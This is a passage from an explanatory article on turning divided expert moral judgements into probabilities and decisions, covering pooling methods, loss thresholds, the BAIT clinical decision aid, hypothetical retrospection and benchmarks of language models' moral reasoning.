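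The difficulty with this answer is that a test based on related cases mostly measures how similar two people's outlooks are. Suppose judge 1 in the example panel, who permits case C, wants to know whether judge 10, who forbids it, is her peer. If she relies only on cases A and B, which were unanimous, everyone on the panel is her peer. If she also counts D and E, judge 10 was wrong both times by her standards, so she can dismiss him, and he can dismiss her on the same grounds. Judges who used this test would therefore conciliate mainly with those who already agreed with them. Relying on the arguments about C itself, as Kelly's later view allows, would not help an outsider choose between the judges either.

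A program that advises on such cases has no opinion of its own to keep, so the steadfast view doesn't apply to it. It still needs a weight for each expert. It also matters whether the experts give their opinions before or after they talk to each other. If the two ethicists talk first and both conciliate, each will report 0.55, which hides their original disagreement. An organiser can detect this disagreement by asking for their probabilities both before and after the discussion.

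### Keeping a range of probabilities

The modeller can also report, without pooling the opinions, that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The group's opinion is then a set of probability distributions, and the modeller updates each one when new evidence arrives. With the evidence from the earlier example, the range moves to between 0.50 and 0.97, whether the ethicists update before or after the modeller combines their opinions.

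The set of probability distributions that represents the experts may contain only their own distributions, or it may also include every weighted average of them (the linear pools). If the experts all treat two variables as independent, so does every distribution in the smaller set, but some of the weighted averages in the larger set may not. Elkin and Pettigrew find that only one version of this set-based approach has all the properties they look for in a pooling method.

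One of those properties concerns bets. Suppose a £1 bet pays out if the act is permissible, and there were some way to settle it. A group with this range would pay at most 20p for the bet and sell it for no less than 90p, so neither ethicist would think either trade a bad one. Between those prices the group would not trade. Real decisions can fall into the same gap. If a doctor should act only when the probability of permissibility is above two thirds, she cannot decide from a range of 0.2 to 0.9. Yang derives a cautious rule for decision makers who dislike this kind of uncertainty, in which they judge each act by the weighting of the experts that makes it look worst. If acting would be much worse than refraining whenever the act is impermissible, the decision follows the ethicist who said 0.2.

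A range also does not show how many experts hold each view. Nine experts at 0.9 and one at 0.2 produce the same range as five at each, and consulting more people never narrows it. A range is therefore most useful for a small panel, or alongside the individual answers.

### Adopting a model's uncertainty

Anyone who acts on a pooled probability also adopts the judgements behind it, as Bird and colleagues argued in 2023 about the outputs of AI systems in general. They think adopting them is justifiable only if the modeller understands what the probabilities mean and can explain them to the user.

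In a standard Bayesian analysis, the posterior expresses someone's beliefs only if the prior and the statistical model expressed her beliefs before she saw the data. Bird and colleagues call this requirement "an impossibly high bar" for complex systems. A large neural network may have thousands of parameters, and nobody has opinions about how they all vary together. Even the much smaller hierarchical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to judges' moral weights needs a prior for 18 group averages and for 171 variances and covariances. Users of such a system know even less about these assumptions than its makers do.

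Bird and colleagues propose that the modeller take ownership of a few judgements about the quantities that matter for the decision. Their method, called posterior belief assessment, treats the outputs of models as evidence, much as a supra-Bayesian treats experts. It needs only averages, variances and correlations:

adjusted estimate = prior estimate + [Cov(X, Z) / Var(Z)] × (Z − expected Z)

Here X is the quantity of interest and Z is the model's output. Suppose the chair of an ethics committee wants to know what share of clinicians would permit an act. She expects about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. She expects a program's estimate to be about 0.5 too, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and she thinks the correlation between the estimate and the true share is 0.5. If the program's estimate is 0.9, hers becomes

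0.5 + (0.025 / 0.0625) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.66

She has had to defend five numbers, all chosen before she saw the output, and a colleague can challenge any of them.

Bird and colleagues tried the method on four models of how the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was spreading in England in December 2021. A statistician first judged how closely each type of model would match reality in each region. The models had no data from Wales, for instance, so the statistician trusted some of them less in the regions bordering it. For the North West, the adjusted estimate was higher than any model's, because the statistician believed that cases there were more closely linked to those in London than the models allowed. For London, the models' estimates reduced the statistician's initial variance by 79.7%. The statistician's prior judgements limited the possible reduction to 83.7%.

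They also prove that the adjusted estimate is at least as close to the truth as any single model's output. But the proof measures closeness by the modeller's own expectations, so it does not guarantee accuracy if those expectations are poor. Epidemiologists can later check their expectations against case counts, and the committee chair could check hers by surveying more clinicians. But if X were whether the act is really permissible, the chair would have to state how strongly the program's output correlates with the moral truth, and she would have no data to check her answer against.

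## From a divided panel to a recommendation

A doctor or an ethics committee needs more than a probability to decide what to do. A 70% chance that an act is permissible may be enough to justify a minor intervention but not an irreversible one. In decision theory, the choice depends on both the probability and a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Thresholds for acting

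Suppose an adviser must recommend either acting or refraining. If it wrongly recommends acting, someone does something impermissible. If it wrongly recommends refraining, someone forgoes a permissible act. That isn't wrong in itself unless the act was also required, but it may deprive a patient of a treatment that would have helped her. A committee that considers wrongly acting three times as bad as wrongly refraining can set the losses at 3 and 1, with no loss for a correct recommendation. Write p for the probability that the act is permissible:

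expected loss of acting = 3 × (1 − p)

expected loss of refraining = 1 × p

Acting has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.75. In general, the threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of the two losses.

In case C of the example panel, six judges permit the act and four forbid it. The model that treats disagreement as error, with reliabilities of 0.8, gives a probability of 0.94 that the act is permissible. The expected losses are 0.18 for acting and 0.94 for refraining, so the adviser should recommend acting. The committee might instead count a recommendation as correct if most judges in the wider population would agree with it. The tally alone gives a probability of 0.73 that most of them would permit the act. The expected losses are then 0.82 for acting and 0.73 for refraining, so the adviser should recommend refraining.

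| Standard for a correct recommendation | 6–4 vote | Advice | 60–40 vote | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent verdict (reliability 0.8) | 0.94 | Act | over 0.99 | Act |
| The view of most judges in the population | 0.73 | Refrain | 0.98 | Act |
| The view of one judge drawn at random | 0.58 | Refrain | 0.60 | Refrain |

The losses are the same in every row. More votes in the same proportion would never change the advice in the last row, because about 40% of the population would still object.

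### Where the losses come from

The claim that wrongly acting is three times as bad as wrongly refraining is a moral judgement that no statistical method can establish, and ethicists who disagree about case C may well disagree about the ratio too. Under the majority standard, the advice for the 6–4 vote switches to acting if the ratio is below about 2.6. With the error model's 0.94, the adviser would recommend refraining only if the ratio exceeded 16.

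Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, give an example in which it is hard to judge how much worse one error is than the other. A student tells her teacher that a classmate sexually assaulted her. One norm is to be cautious, because punishing an innocent person is much worse than excusing a guilty one. Another is to believe the student, because women's complaints of assault so often go unanswered. Many people find both norms compelling, but few would claim that one is precisely eleven times as important as the other. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a wrongly dismissed complaint, the probability threshold for acting on the complaint is 0.91. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

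Babic and Johnson King discuss what the teacher should believe, and they argue that moral costs can properly affect her credence. An adviser has a practical reason to keep the probability separate from the costs. A user who rejects the committee's ratio can apply her own only if the probability does not already include somebody else's view of the costs.

Averaging over possible ratios does not settle the matter either. Suppose the committee's chair thinks wrongly acting is equally likely to be just as bad as wrongly refraining or five times as bad. If she fixes the loss from wrongly refraining at 1, the average loss from wrongly acting is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. If she fixes the loss from wrongly acting at 1, the loss from wrongly refraining is either 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6, and the threshold is 0.63. At a probability of 0.73, she would refrain on the first calculation and act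 on the second, although only the unit has changed. The same problem arises when a modeller averages ethical theories that have no common scale.

### A decision aid built from clinicians' choices

BAIT, short for behavioural artificial intelligence technology, estimates what share of a group of clinicians would recommend a treatment. It relies on discrete choice theory, which economists use to infer from people's choices how much weight they give each feature of the options. The paper *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the method on a decision about newborns with necrotising enterocolitis, a disease of the intestines that mostly affects very premature infants. The clinician has to recommend either surgery or comfort care to the parents. About 30 to 40% of premature infants with the diagnosis need emergency surgery and will die without it. But up to half may die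 during or soon after the operation, and over three-quarters have long-term problems such as impaired brain development.

Two paediatric surgeons and two neonatologists (specialists in newborns) selected 14 factors that might affect this recommendation. The researchers combined these factors into 35 hypothetical infants, choosing combinations that would reveal as much as possible about the weights. Fifteen experts (11 neonatologists and 4 surgeons) then said whether they would recommend surgery for each infant, which gave 525 answers.

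The model adds up the weights for an infant's characteristics and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of recommending surgery. It uses the same formula as Kim and colleagues' model of lay judges, but all 15 experts share a single set of weights. A weight of *w* multiplies the odds of a recommendation to operate by *e* to the power *w*. Five factors account for about three-quarters of the total importance of all 14:

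| Change in the infant's case | Weight | Odds of recommending surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Born at 30 weeks instead of 24 | 2.86 | × 17 |
| Brain ultrasound suggests a good prognosis instead of a bad one | 2.78 | × 16 |
| Birth weight 1,500 g instead of 500 g | 2.51 | × 12 |
| Parents favour surgery instead of comfort care | 2.15 | × 8.6 |
| No other congenital condition instead of a serious one | 1.75 | × 5.8 |

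The infant's sex had almost no effect, with a weight of 0.02.

For a new case in which the parents favour comfort care, BAIT might report 18%. This is the estimated chance that an expert drawn at random from the group would recommend surgery, not the infant's chance of survival or the probability that surgery is right. If the parents favoured surgery and nothing else changed, the figure would rise to 65%. Because the figure already reflects the parents' wishes, a clinician who adjusted it further for those wishes would count them twice.

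Ten Broeke and colleagues fitted the published model by maximum likelihood, which finds the single best-fitting set of weights. They describe no priors, so the model is not Bayesian. A Bayesian version could put a range around the 18%, and a hierarchical one could also show whether an output of 50% came from undecided experts or from two firmly opposed camps. Bayes' rule would suit their suggestion that BAIT should update itself after every real decision.

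On average, the model's predicted share of experts recommending surgery was within 4.5 percentage points of the actual share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers checked the fit on the same 35 scenarios they had used to estimate the model's 22 parameters. They warn that BAIT could pass on the experts' misjudgements, especially if the experts all come from one hospital. They recommend using it to show what colleagues would do, alongside guidelines on what a clinician should do.

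### Later evaluations of BAIT

In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) compared BAIT's output with decisions doctors in Groningen had made for 40 real infants. They used one model based on 17 experts from the same hospital and another based on 62 experts from across the Netherlands. For each model, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the infants who had surgery from those who received comfort care.

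| | Hospital model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Median output for the 20 infants who had surgery | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Median output for the 20 who received comfort care | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| Cut-off for advising surgery | 76% | 89% |
| Infants for whom the advice matched the decision | 34 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The models clearly distinguish the two groups. But the researchers chose each cut-off on the same 40 infants they used to measure accuracy, so both models would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. Clinicians also filled in the factors from old records and may have known what had happened to the infant. A match shows only that BAIT reproduces what doctors did, since nobody knows which decisions were right.

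The cut-offs are surprisingly high. About three-quarters of the infants who received comfort care scored above 56% on the national model, which implies that most experts nationally would have operated on them. Experts may choose surgery more readily for a hypothetical infant than for a real one. The Groningen doctors may also have been more cautious than their colleagues elsewhere, which would fit the hospital model's lower figures for these infants. A user who took "over 50%" as advice to operate would have disagreed with the doctors about most of the infants who received comfort care.

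Verhoeven and colleagues recognised that choosing a cut-off involves a moral choice. A low cut-off makes it less likely that an infant with a good prognosis goes without surgery, while a high one gives priority to sparing infants a poor quality of life. To avoid taking sides, they chose the point where the two error rates were equal, though this still takes a moral position, roughly that the two mistakes matter equally.

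BAIT's percentages measure agreement, whereas the thresholds in a loss calculation apply to the probability that an act is right. So the hospital model's 76% does not show that the doctors thought wrongly operating was three times as bad as wrongly withholding surgery, even though it is close to the threshold of 0.75 derived earlier. If it did, the national model's 89% would show that the same doctors, judging the same infants, thought it was eight times as bad.

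Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, applied the method to adults on life support. Twenty-six intensive care specialists and ten doctors training in the field, from two Amsterdam hospitals, judged whether to continue treatment, withdraw it, or continue it for a one-week trial period for each of 25 hypothetical patients.

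The published weights can be used to predict how the doctors would divide over a particular patient, such as a 70-year-old woman who is somewhat frail, is suffering severely and has stopped improving. Before admission she could expect to live for one to five years, and she would probably leave intensive care with mild heart problems and moderate lung problems. If she would possibly accept the resulting disabilities, the model predicts that 42% of the doctors would continue treatment, 41% would choose the trial and 17% would withdraw treatment. If she would most likely find them unacceptable, the figures are 6%, 25% and 69%.

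Grouping these options differently can change the impression the display gives. In the first version of the example, 83% of the doctors would keep treating the patient for now, but 58% would either stop treatment or set a time limit. Frailty also affected the trainees' judgements much more than the specialists', so the percentages for a frail patient depend on the mix of trainees and specialists.

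Thoral and colleagues have built the display but do not report whether it improves decisions. Employees of Councyl, a Dutch company, co-wrote all three BAIT papers, so none is an independent evaluation.

### Abstaining or consulting another judge

An adviser can also refer a case to a full committee instead of making a recommendation. Suppose that referral carries a loss of 0.3, wrongly refraining a loss of 1, and wrongly acting a loss of 3. The adviser should then recommend acting if p is above 0.9, recommend refraining if p is below 0.3, and otherwise refer the case. For the 6–4 vote, the adviser would recommend acting under the error model, where p is 0.94, but would refer the case under the majority standard, where p is 0.73. If referral carried a loss above 0.75, the adviser should never refer, because the better of the two recommendations never has an expected loss above 0.75.

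Abstaining may not be possible when time is short. An infant who needs surgery will die while a committee waits to meet, so delaying has the same effect as deciding not to operate. The one-week trial that Thoral and colleagues offered is often a better middle course, because it keeps the patient alive while the doctors learn how she responds.

Another option is to ask one more judge. Her opinion is worth having if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the cost of consulting her:

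expected gain = expected loss now − average expected loss after hearing her verdict

Under the majority standard, the adviser currently recommends refraining, with an expected loss of 0.73. An eleventh judge would permit the act with probability 0.58. If she permitted it, the probability of a permissive majority would rise to 0.81 and the advice would change to acting, with an expected loss of 0.58. If she forbade it, the probability would fall to 0.61 and the advice would stay the same. The average expected loss after hearing her is 0.59, so consulting her is worthwhile if doing so adds less than 0.13 to the loss.

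In the error model, consulting an eleventh judge adds no value, because even if she forbids the act, the probability that it is permissible falls only from 0.94 to 0.80, which is still above the threshold. Consulting two more judges could change the recommendation. There is a 7.5% chance that both would forbid the act, which would lower the probability to 0.5 and make refraining better by 1 unit. Consulting both is therefore worth up to 0.075 units, but a program that evaluated only one further judge at a time would not detect this value.

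If the standard is the view of one judge drawn at random, an eleventh verdict could raise the probability only from 0.58 to 0.62, so it would not change the advice. A verdict from a new judge who shares the others' training would add less information than these calculations imply.

### Language models that rarely hesitate

A language model used as an adviser might not abstain even when given the option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, FAccT 2026) compared people's decisions with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors. According to a Penn State University news article (Fetzer, 2026), the human answers came from earlier studies whose participants had no specified medical training.

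In the main experiment, two patients needed the same kidney. They differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, how many dependants they had, or more than one of these. The researchers put 14 such pairs to each model 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the eight models with reported figures did so in 0.2 to 6.2% of theirs.

This difference alone does not show that the models were overconfident. Much of the variation among people comes from differences in their values, and asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users will consult the same model, so its answers should reflect the range of human opinion. An adviser could do that by reporting the split, without giving users different answers at random.

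The researchers then added a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models also gave decisive answers in cases that divide people. In scenarios from another study, they matched the human choice when over 90% of people agreed, but in several controversial scenarios, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected.

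As a remedy, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on 1,320 other decisions by the same people. With the coin available, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 64%, so a language model had little advantage for this task.

None of the four models chose to flip a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people's indecision is. If people flipped in a quarter of cases, and nothing about a case predicted whether they would, a model that flipped equally often would miss 75% of their flips even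 though its overall rate was right. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of human answers, which would be a fairer target.

A coin flip also differs from abstention. It settles the matter by giving both patients an equal chance, whereas an adviser that abstains leaves the decision to someone else. A model trained to flip coins may therefore not have learned when to refer a case to an ethics committee.

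### How a visible split affects people's judgements

Showing users how the experts divided avoids choosing a threshold for them, because they can apply their own view of the losses. It may also avoid some of the harms that critics expect from automated advice. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed the reasons given in 44 publications. Supporters hoped that such tools would help staff in small hospitals without an ethics service. Critics feared that the tools would reduce deliberation to statistical correlations and leave clinicians less practised at recognising ethical problems. Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research, so these hopes and fears were mostly predictions.

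A split also influences the moral judgements of people who learn about it. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on 2,159 lay adults recruited online. Each participant read two everyday dilemmas from a collection of 135 that people had posted on Reddit. They judged whether the writer was at fault, said how confident they were, saw information about other people's verdicts, and then answered again.

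The information came from 54,827 verdicts by Reddit users, but no participant saw the users' arguments. Some participants saw what percentage of users agreed with them, which the researchers call controversy. Others saw how many users on each side sounded certain, and a third group saw both. A control group did an unrelated task between its two answers.

| Information shown | Changed verdict or became less confident | Kept verdict and became more confident |
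|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out answers that were already at maximum confidence, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those in the previous column.

Chen and colleagues assigned the displays at random, so the differences from the control group are good evidence that the displays changed people's judgements. Being in a minority was associated with the largest effect. Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgements weakened when most users disagreed with them, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. This evidence is less direct because the researchers did not assign people to a minority, and those who gave unpopular verdicts may have differed in other ways.

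Among people who could also see the split, judgements were still weakened less often when users who agreed with them were more confident, but confidence on the opposing side no longer had a clear effect. This could help a well-founded minority view survive or protect a mistaken one from correction. The study cannot show which, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers.

The participants were not clinicians, and the study measured only their immediate reactions. Experts might be less easily swayed by strangers on Reddit but more easily swayed by respected colleagues. If clinicians respond similarly, a display such as BAIT's could gradually create the agreement it reports. A doctor who would have recommended surgery might change her mind after learning that only 18% of her colleagues would. If the program then treated her decision as new data, as ten Broeke and colleagues' proposal for continuous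 updating would allow, the next doctor would see a lower figure. Recording each doctor's verdict before showing the percentage would prevent this.

### Choosing acts that one could defend afterwards

Calculating an expected loss requires a number for how bad each outcome is. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks such numbers are often unavailable. A holiday in Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how many times more. His alternative, hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine each way an act could turn out, look back on the choice from there, and ask whether one could still defend it given what one knew at the time.

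Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday. If she loses the toss, she gets nothing, but she can say that she had a good chance of something far better. If she takes the apple, she cannot give a comparable reason for passing up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this idea into a program. It takes a list of each act's possible outcomes and their probabilities. An outcome is indefensible if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

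1. Did it violate a moral principle that an outcome of another act would not have violated?
2. Was the chosen act more likely than the other one to violate that principle?

For a utilitarian theory, the questions become whether the other outcome was better and whether the other act had a higher expected value. The program chooses an act whose outcomes are all defensible. If no act qualifies, it chooses the one with the highest probability of a defensible outcome.

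In their example, a student searches a university library's system the night before a test. The system can use her classmates' borrowing records to identify the book that would help. If it recommends the book, she will pass with probability 0.54, and otherwise with probability 0.30. If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. Adding a rule against misusing the classmates' data makes every outcome of recommending it indefensible. Not recommending it is defensible if she passes, which has probability 0.30, so the program makes no recommendation. A trivial rule would have had the same effect, because the program checks only whether an outcome violates a rule, not how much the violation matters.

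When a single theory scores outcomes on an ordinary numerical scale, the procedure always chooses the act with the highest expected value. All of that act's outcomes are defensible because no other act has a higher expected value. Every act with a lower expected value has at least one indefensible outcome, because its worst result must be worse than the best act's best result. The procedure can therefore disagree with maximising expected value only when the designer includes several theories or ranks some goods above others. Ranking removes the need to compare goods numerically, for example by saying how many apples a holiday is worth. But it also means that even a tiny chance of a higher-ranked good outweighs any amount of a lower-ranked one, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

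The procedure needs no common scale across theories, unlike expected choiceworthiness, which averages the theories' scores. It also does not use credences. In the earlier example based on case C, one theory favoured acting (credence 0.6) and another opposed it (credence 0.4). If the two theories rank equally, neither acting nor refraining is defensible under both, so the procedure cannot choose between them. The result would be the same if nine in ten judges favoured the act.

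*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure from single acts to plans, which specify what to do in each situation that may arise. For each theory, the program calculates the probability that a plan will end in an outcome indefensible under that theory. It adds these probabilities and chooses the plan with the lowest total. A designer can also rank one theory above another, so that objections under the lower-ranked theory do not count against a plan that is better under the higher-ranked one.

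Their example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In a simple version, Hal has a 0.84 probability of dying if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he steals, the expected number of deaths is 0.5. Suppose these are the only two plans, and that one theory aims to minimise deaths while an equally ranked one forbids stealing. Waiting is indefensible under the first theory if Hal dies, so its total is 0.84. Stealing is defensible under the first theory but certain to violate the second, so its total is 1. The procedure therefore recommends waiting, which has the lower total.

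In the researchers' longer version, the program recommends stealing even when the rule against stealing is included. Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each ten-minute period without insulin, and the police may catch him on the way. With Hal's welfare and Carla's as equally ranked theories, the plan to steal has a total of 0.109, and adding the rule raises it to 0.237. The increase, 0.128, is the probability that Hal survives two periods and avoids arrest (0.4² × 0.8), so the rule seems to count only against futures in which he commits the theft. An absolute prohibition therefore has little influence on a plan that will probably fail before Hal can break the rule.

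Replacing the rule with one that permits stealing if Hal compensates Carla lowers the total to 0.147, and the program's recommendation is for Hal to leave the larger of two sums of money. If Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, he must stay at home, because taking her insulin would put her at risk.

Each of these calculations took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of ways a plan can unfold may grow exponentially with the plan's length, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. They expect the method's arguments to make a machine's decisions easier to explain, but neither paper tests whether people find those arguments convincing.

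## Testing the models and justifying the choice of judges

If it rains on about 70 of the hundred days to which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts are calibrated. A committee can test a model of ethicists' verdicts in the same way, by collecting every verdict to which the model gave about a 70% chance of being "permissible" and counting how many were. It can't test a 70% probability that an act *is* permissible this way, because nobody later observes whether it was.

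### Calibration and log loss

Testing calibration takes a lot of data. If a model gives each of 100 independent verdicts a 0.6 probability of being permissive, chance alone could produce anything from about 50 to 70 permissive verdicts. Verdicts by the same judge or on the same case tend to be correlated, so a test with a real panel needs more than 100 verdicts.

A calibrated forecast can also be useless if it doesn't distinguish between cases. The judges in the example panel answered "permissible" 28 times out of 50. A program that gave "permissible" a probability of 0.56 for every verdict would be perfectly calibrated on that panel, even though it would make the same forecast for case A, which every judge permitted, and case B, which every judge forbade.

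Log loss penalises both bad calibration and uninformative forecasts. For each verdict, it takes the probability the model gave to the answer the judge actually chose, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If a share q of the judges permit an act and the model's forecast for each of them is p,

average log loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p equals q, so a modeller can't improve her score by exaggerating her confidence or by hedging. The table shows how four forecasts score against the 6–4 vote on case C.

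| Forecast that a judge will permit | Source of the forecast | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A coin | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | The panel's own split | 0.67 |
| 0.76 | The error model's forecast of a verdict, with reliability 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.94 | The error model's probability that the latent verdict is "permissible" | 1.16 |

The last row exaggerates how badly the error model does, because it treats 0.94 as the model's forecast of a judge's verdict. The 0.94 is a probability about the correct answer, and under the model a fifth of judges get that answer wrong. The model's forecast of a judge's verdict is therefore 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76. That still scores worse than a forecast of 0.5, which is some evidence that judges are not 80% reliable on cases like C. It is no evidence about whether C has a correct verdict, or which verdict that would be.

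An error model can forecast as well as any rival. After judges vote 60–40 that an act is permissible, a model with a reliability of 0.6 assigns a probability close to 1 that the act is permissible, and a probability of 0.60 that the next judge will permit it. A modeller who thinks there is no correct verdict, and only estimates the share of judges who permit the act, also forecasts 0.60. So does one who thinks the act is impermissible and that each judge is right only 40% of the time. Further votes on the case can't show which of these three views is right. Votes on other cases could show that a reliability of 0.6 is wrong in general, but every forecast stays the same if a modeller reverses every latent verdict and swaps each judge's chances of being right and wrong. Only the assumption that judges are right more often than wrong rules out the reversed version.

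### Held-out judges

A model usually fits the verdicts it was fitted to better than it fits new ones. To account for this, the modeller can leave out one judge, fit the model to the rest, predict the missing judge's verdicts, and repeat this for each judge.

With a uniform prior, the simple tally forecasts a missing judge's verdict from the verdicts of the other nine. If she permitted case C, the others split 5–4 in favour of permitting it, and the model gives her verdict a probability of 6/11, or 0.55. If she forbade it, they split 6–3 in favour of permitting it, and the model gives her verdict a probability of only 4/11, or 0.36. Another version of the model forecasts her verdict on D or E using only the colleagues who agreed with her about C.

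| Forecast for the missing judge | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| A coin, any case | 0.69 |
| Tally of the other nine, on C, D or E | 0.77 |
| Her verdict on D, given her verdict on C | 0.18 |
| Her verdict on E, given her verdict on C | 0.82 |

The tally predicts a left-out judge's verdict worse than a coin flip because there are only nine votes, and leaving a judge out always moves the forecast away from her own answer. Knowing her verdict on C makes her verdict on D easy to predict but doesn't help with E. This supports the earlier doubt that the panel has only two latent groups.

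Which data to leave out when fitting a model, and then test it on, depends on what the model is for. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predicted people's later Moral Machine answers from their earlier ones, which tests how well a model predicts people already in its data. A model meant to predict new ethicists' judgements needs a test on left-out judges, and one meant to advise on new dilemmas needs a test on left-out cases. BAIT was checked on the same 35 scenarios that had supplied its weights, so the check tested neither new judges nor new cases.

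### Simulated panels and sensitivity

A modeller can also simulate verdicts from a panel with known values or reliabilities and check whether her model recovers those values or reliabilities. Simulating verdicts from a rival theory is more revealing. Suppose that no correct verdict exists, and that ten judges come from the population used earlier, with two latent groups in a 60–40 mix, so that each judge permits a C-type case with probability 0.58. An error model with a reliability of 0.8 will then assign a probability of at least 94% to one answer in 78% of panels. That answer will be "permissible" in 58% of all panels and "impermissible" in 20%. This result would show a committee that a high probability from the error model does not mean that the case has a correct answer.

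Sensitivity analysis measures how far an assumption can change before the advice does. With a 6–4 vote and a reliability of 0.8, the error model's probability of "permissible" exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.75 for acting whenever the prior is above 0.16. With an even prior, it exceeds the threshold whenever the reliability is above 0.63. The prior therefore matters little here, but a different reliability, which is much harder to justify for ethicists, could easily reverse the advice.

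The same test works for the panel's membership. Under the majority standard, the 6–4 vote gave a probability of 0.73 and the advice to refrain. If any one of the four judges who forbade the act had been absent, the probability would have been 0.83 and the adviser would have recommended acting. The error model's advice stays the same if any single judge is removed, with a probability of 0.80 or 0.98 depending on which judge it is. But the advice is stable because the modeller assumed that the judges are reliable, so its stability does not show that it is good. Changing the mix of groups on the panel can have a larger effect than removing one person.

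### What a list of verdicts leaves out

Suppose that, of the four judges who forbid treatment in case C, two do so because the patient has refused it and two because they think it would harm her. If she then consents, the first two no longer object, but the other two still do. Nobody could predict this from a record of four "impermissible" verdicts, or notice that a judge had relied on an outdated survival rate or a bad argument.

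Most tests of language models' moral abilities share this weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one collected verdicts from models, and 52 (75%) compared them with a reference, such as the views of crowd workers or experts. Only 27 (39%) evaluated the quality of the models' reasoning, and 10 (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

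Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, there is no attainable moral ground truth to score a model against. They would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. The share of experts who agree with a verdict could help define the acceptable range, since it's hard to call a verdict unreasonable if four in ten ethicists hold it. That share would not be enough on its own, because nearly everyone in a profession may share an unreasonable view.

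### Scoring the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a user wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system must act by itself. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as mentioning a particular person's interests, and weighted each from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. A second expert then reviewed the list. The 53 experts, who all had either a doctorate or a lower degree plus relevant professional experience, produced 23,018 criteria in total.

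The researchers tested whether the criteria favoured one side. For each of 30 dilemmas, some experts wrote a good argument for one conclusion and others wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only 30 dilemmas, the result is consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.09, but the criteria clearly don't just reward agreement with whoever wrote them. The criteria also distinguished between arguments that experts had deliberately written to be poor, middling and good.

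In the main test, a language model checked the visible reasoning of 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones. On average, the models met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harmful or illegal advice but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other. Scores were almost uncorrelated with performance in mathematics or programming. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion.

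A high score shows that a model's reasoning covers what experts think it should, but not that the conclusion is right or that the written reasoning produced it. The data also cannot show how experts disagree about reasons, because each dilemma has a single list of criteria and the review removed any differences between the list's two authors. If several experts had independently weighted the same criteria, a hierarchical model could estimate how much weight each of them gives to, say, a patient's refusal, without inferring it from verdicts.

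In a separate test, the models had to reason within one named theory. On average, they met 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for act utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics. A machine that combines theories by credence could therefore represent some theories less faithfully than others, even if its credences were right.

### Language models, philosophers and lay people

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared the moral reasoning of six language models with that of people. Members of the public saw two anonymous answers to a dilemma and chose the better one on five skills, including spotting the morally relevant features, weighing them and noticing what further information would help. The researchers used these choices to estimate a skill score for each source of answers. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers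 one answer to the other. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model uses the same formula to turn a gap in utility into the probability of a choice.

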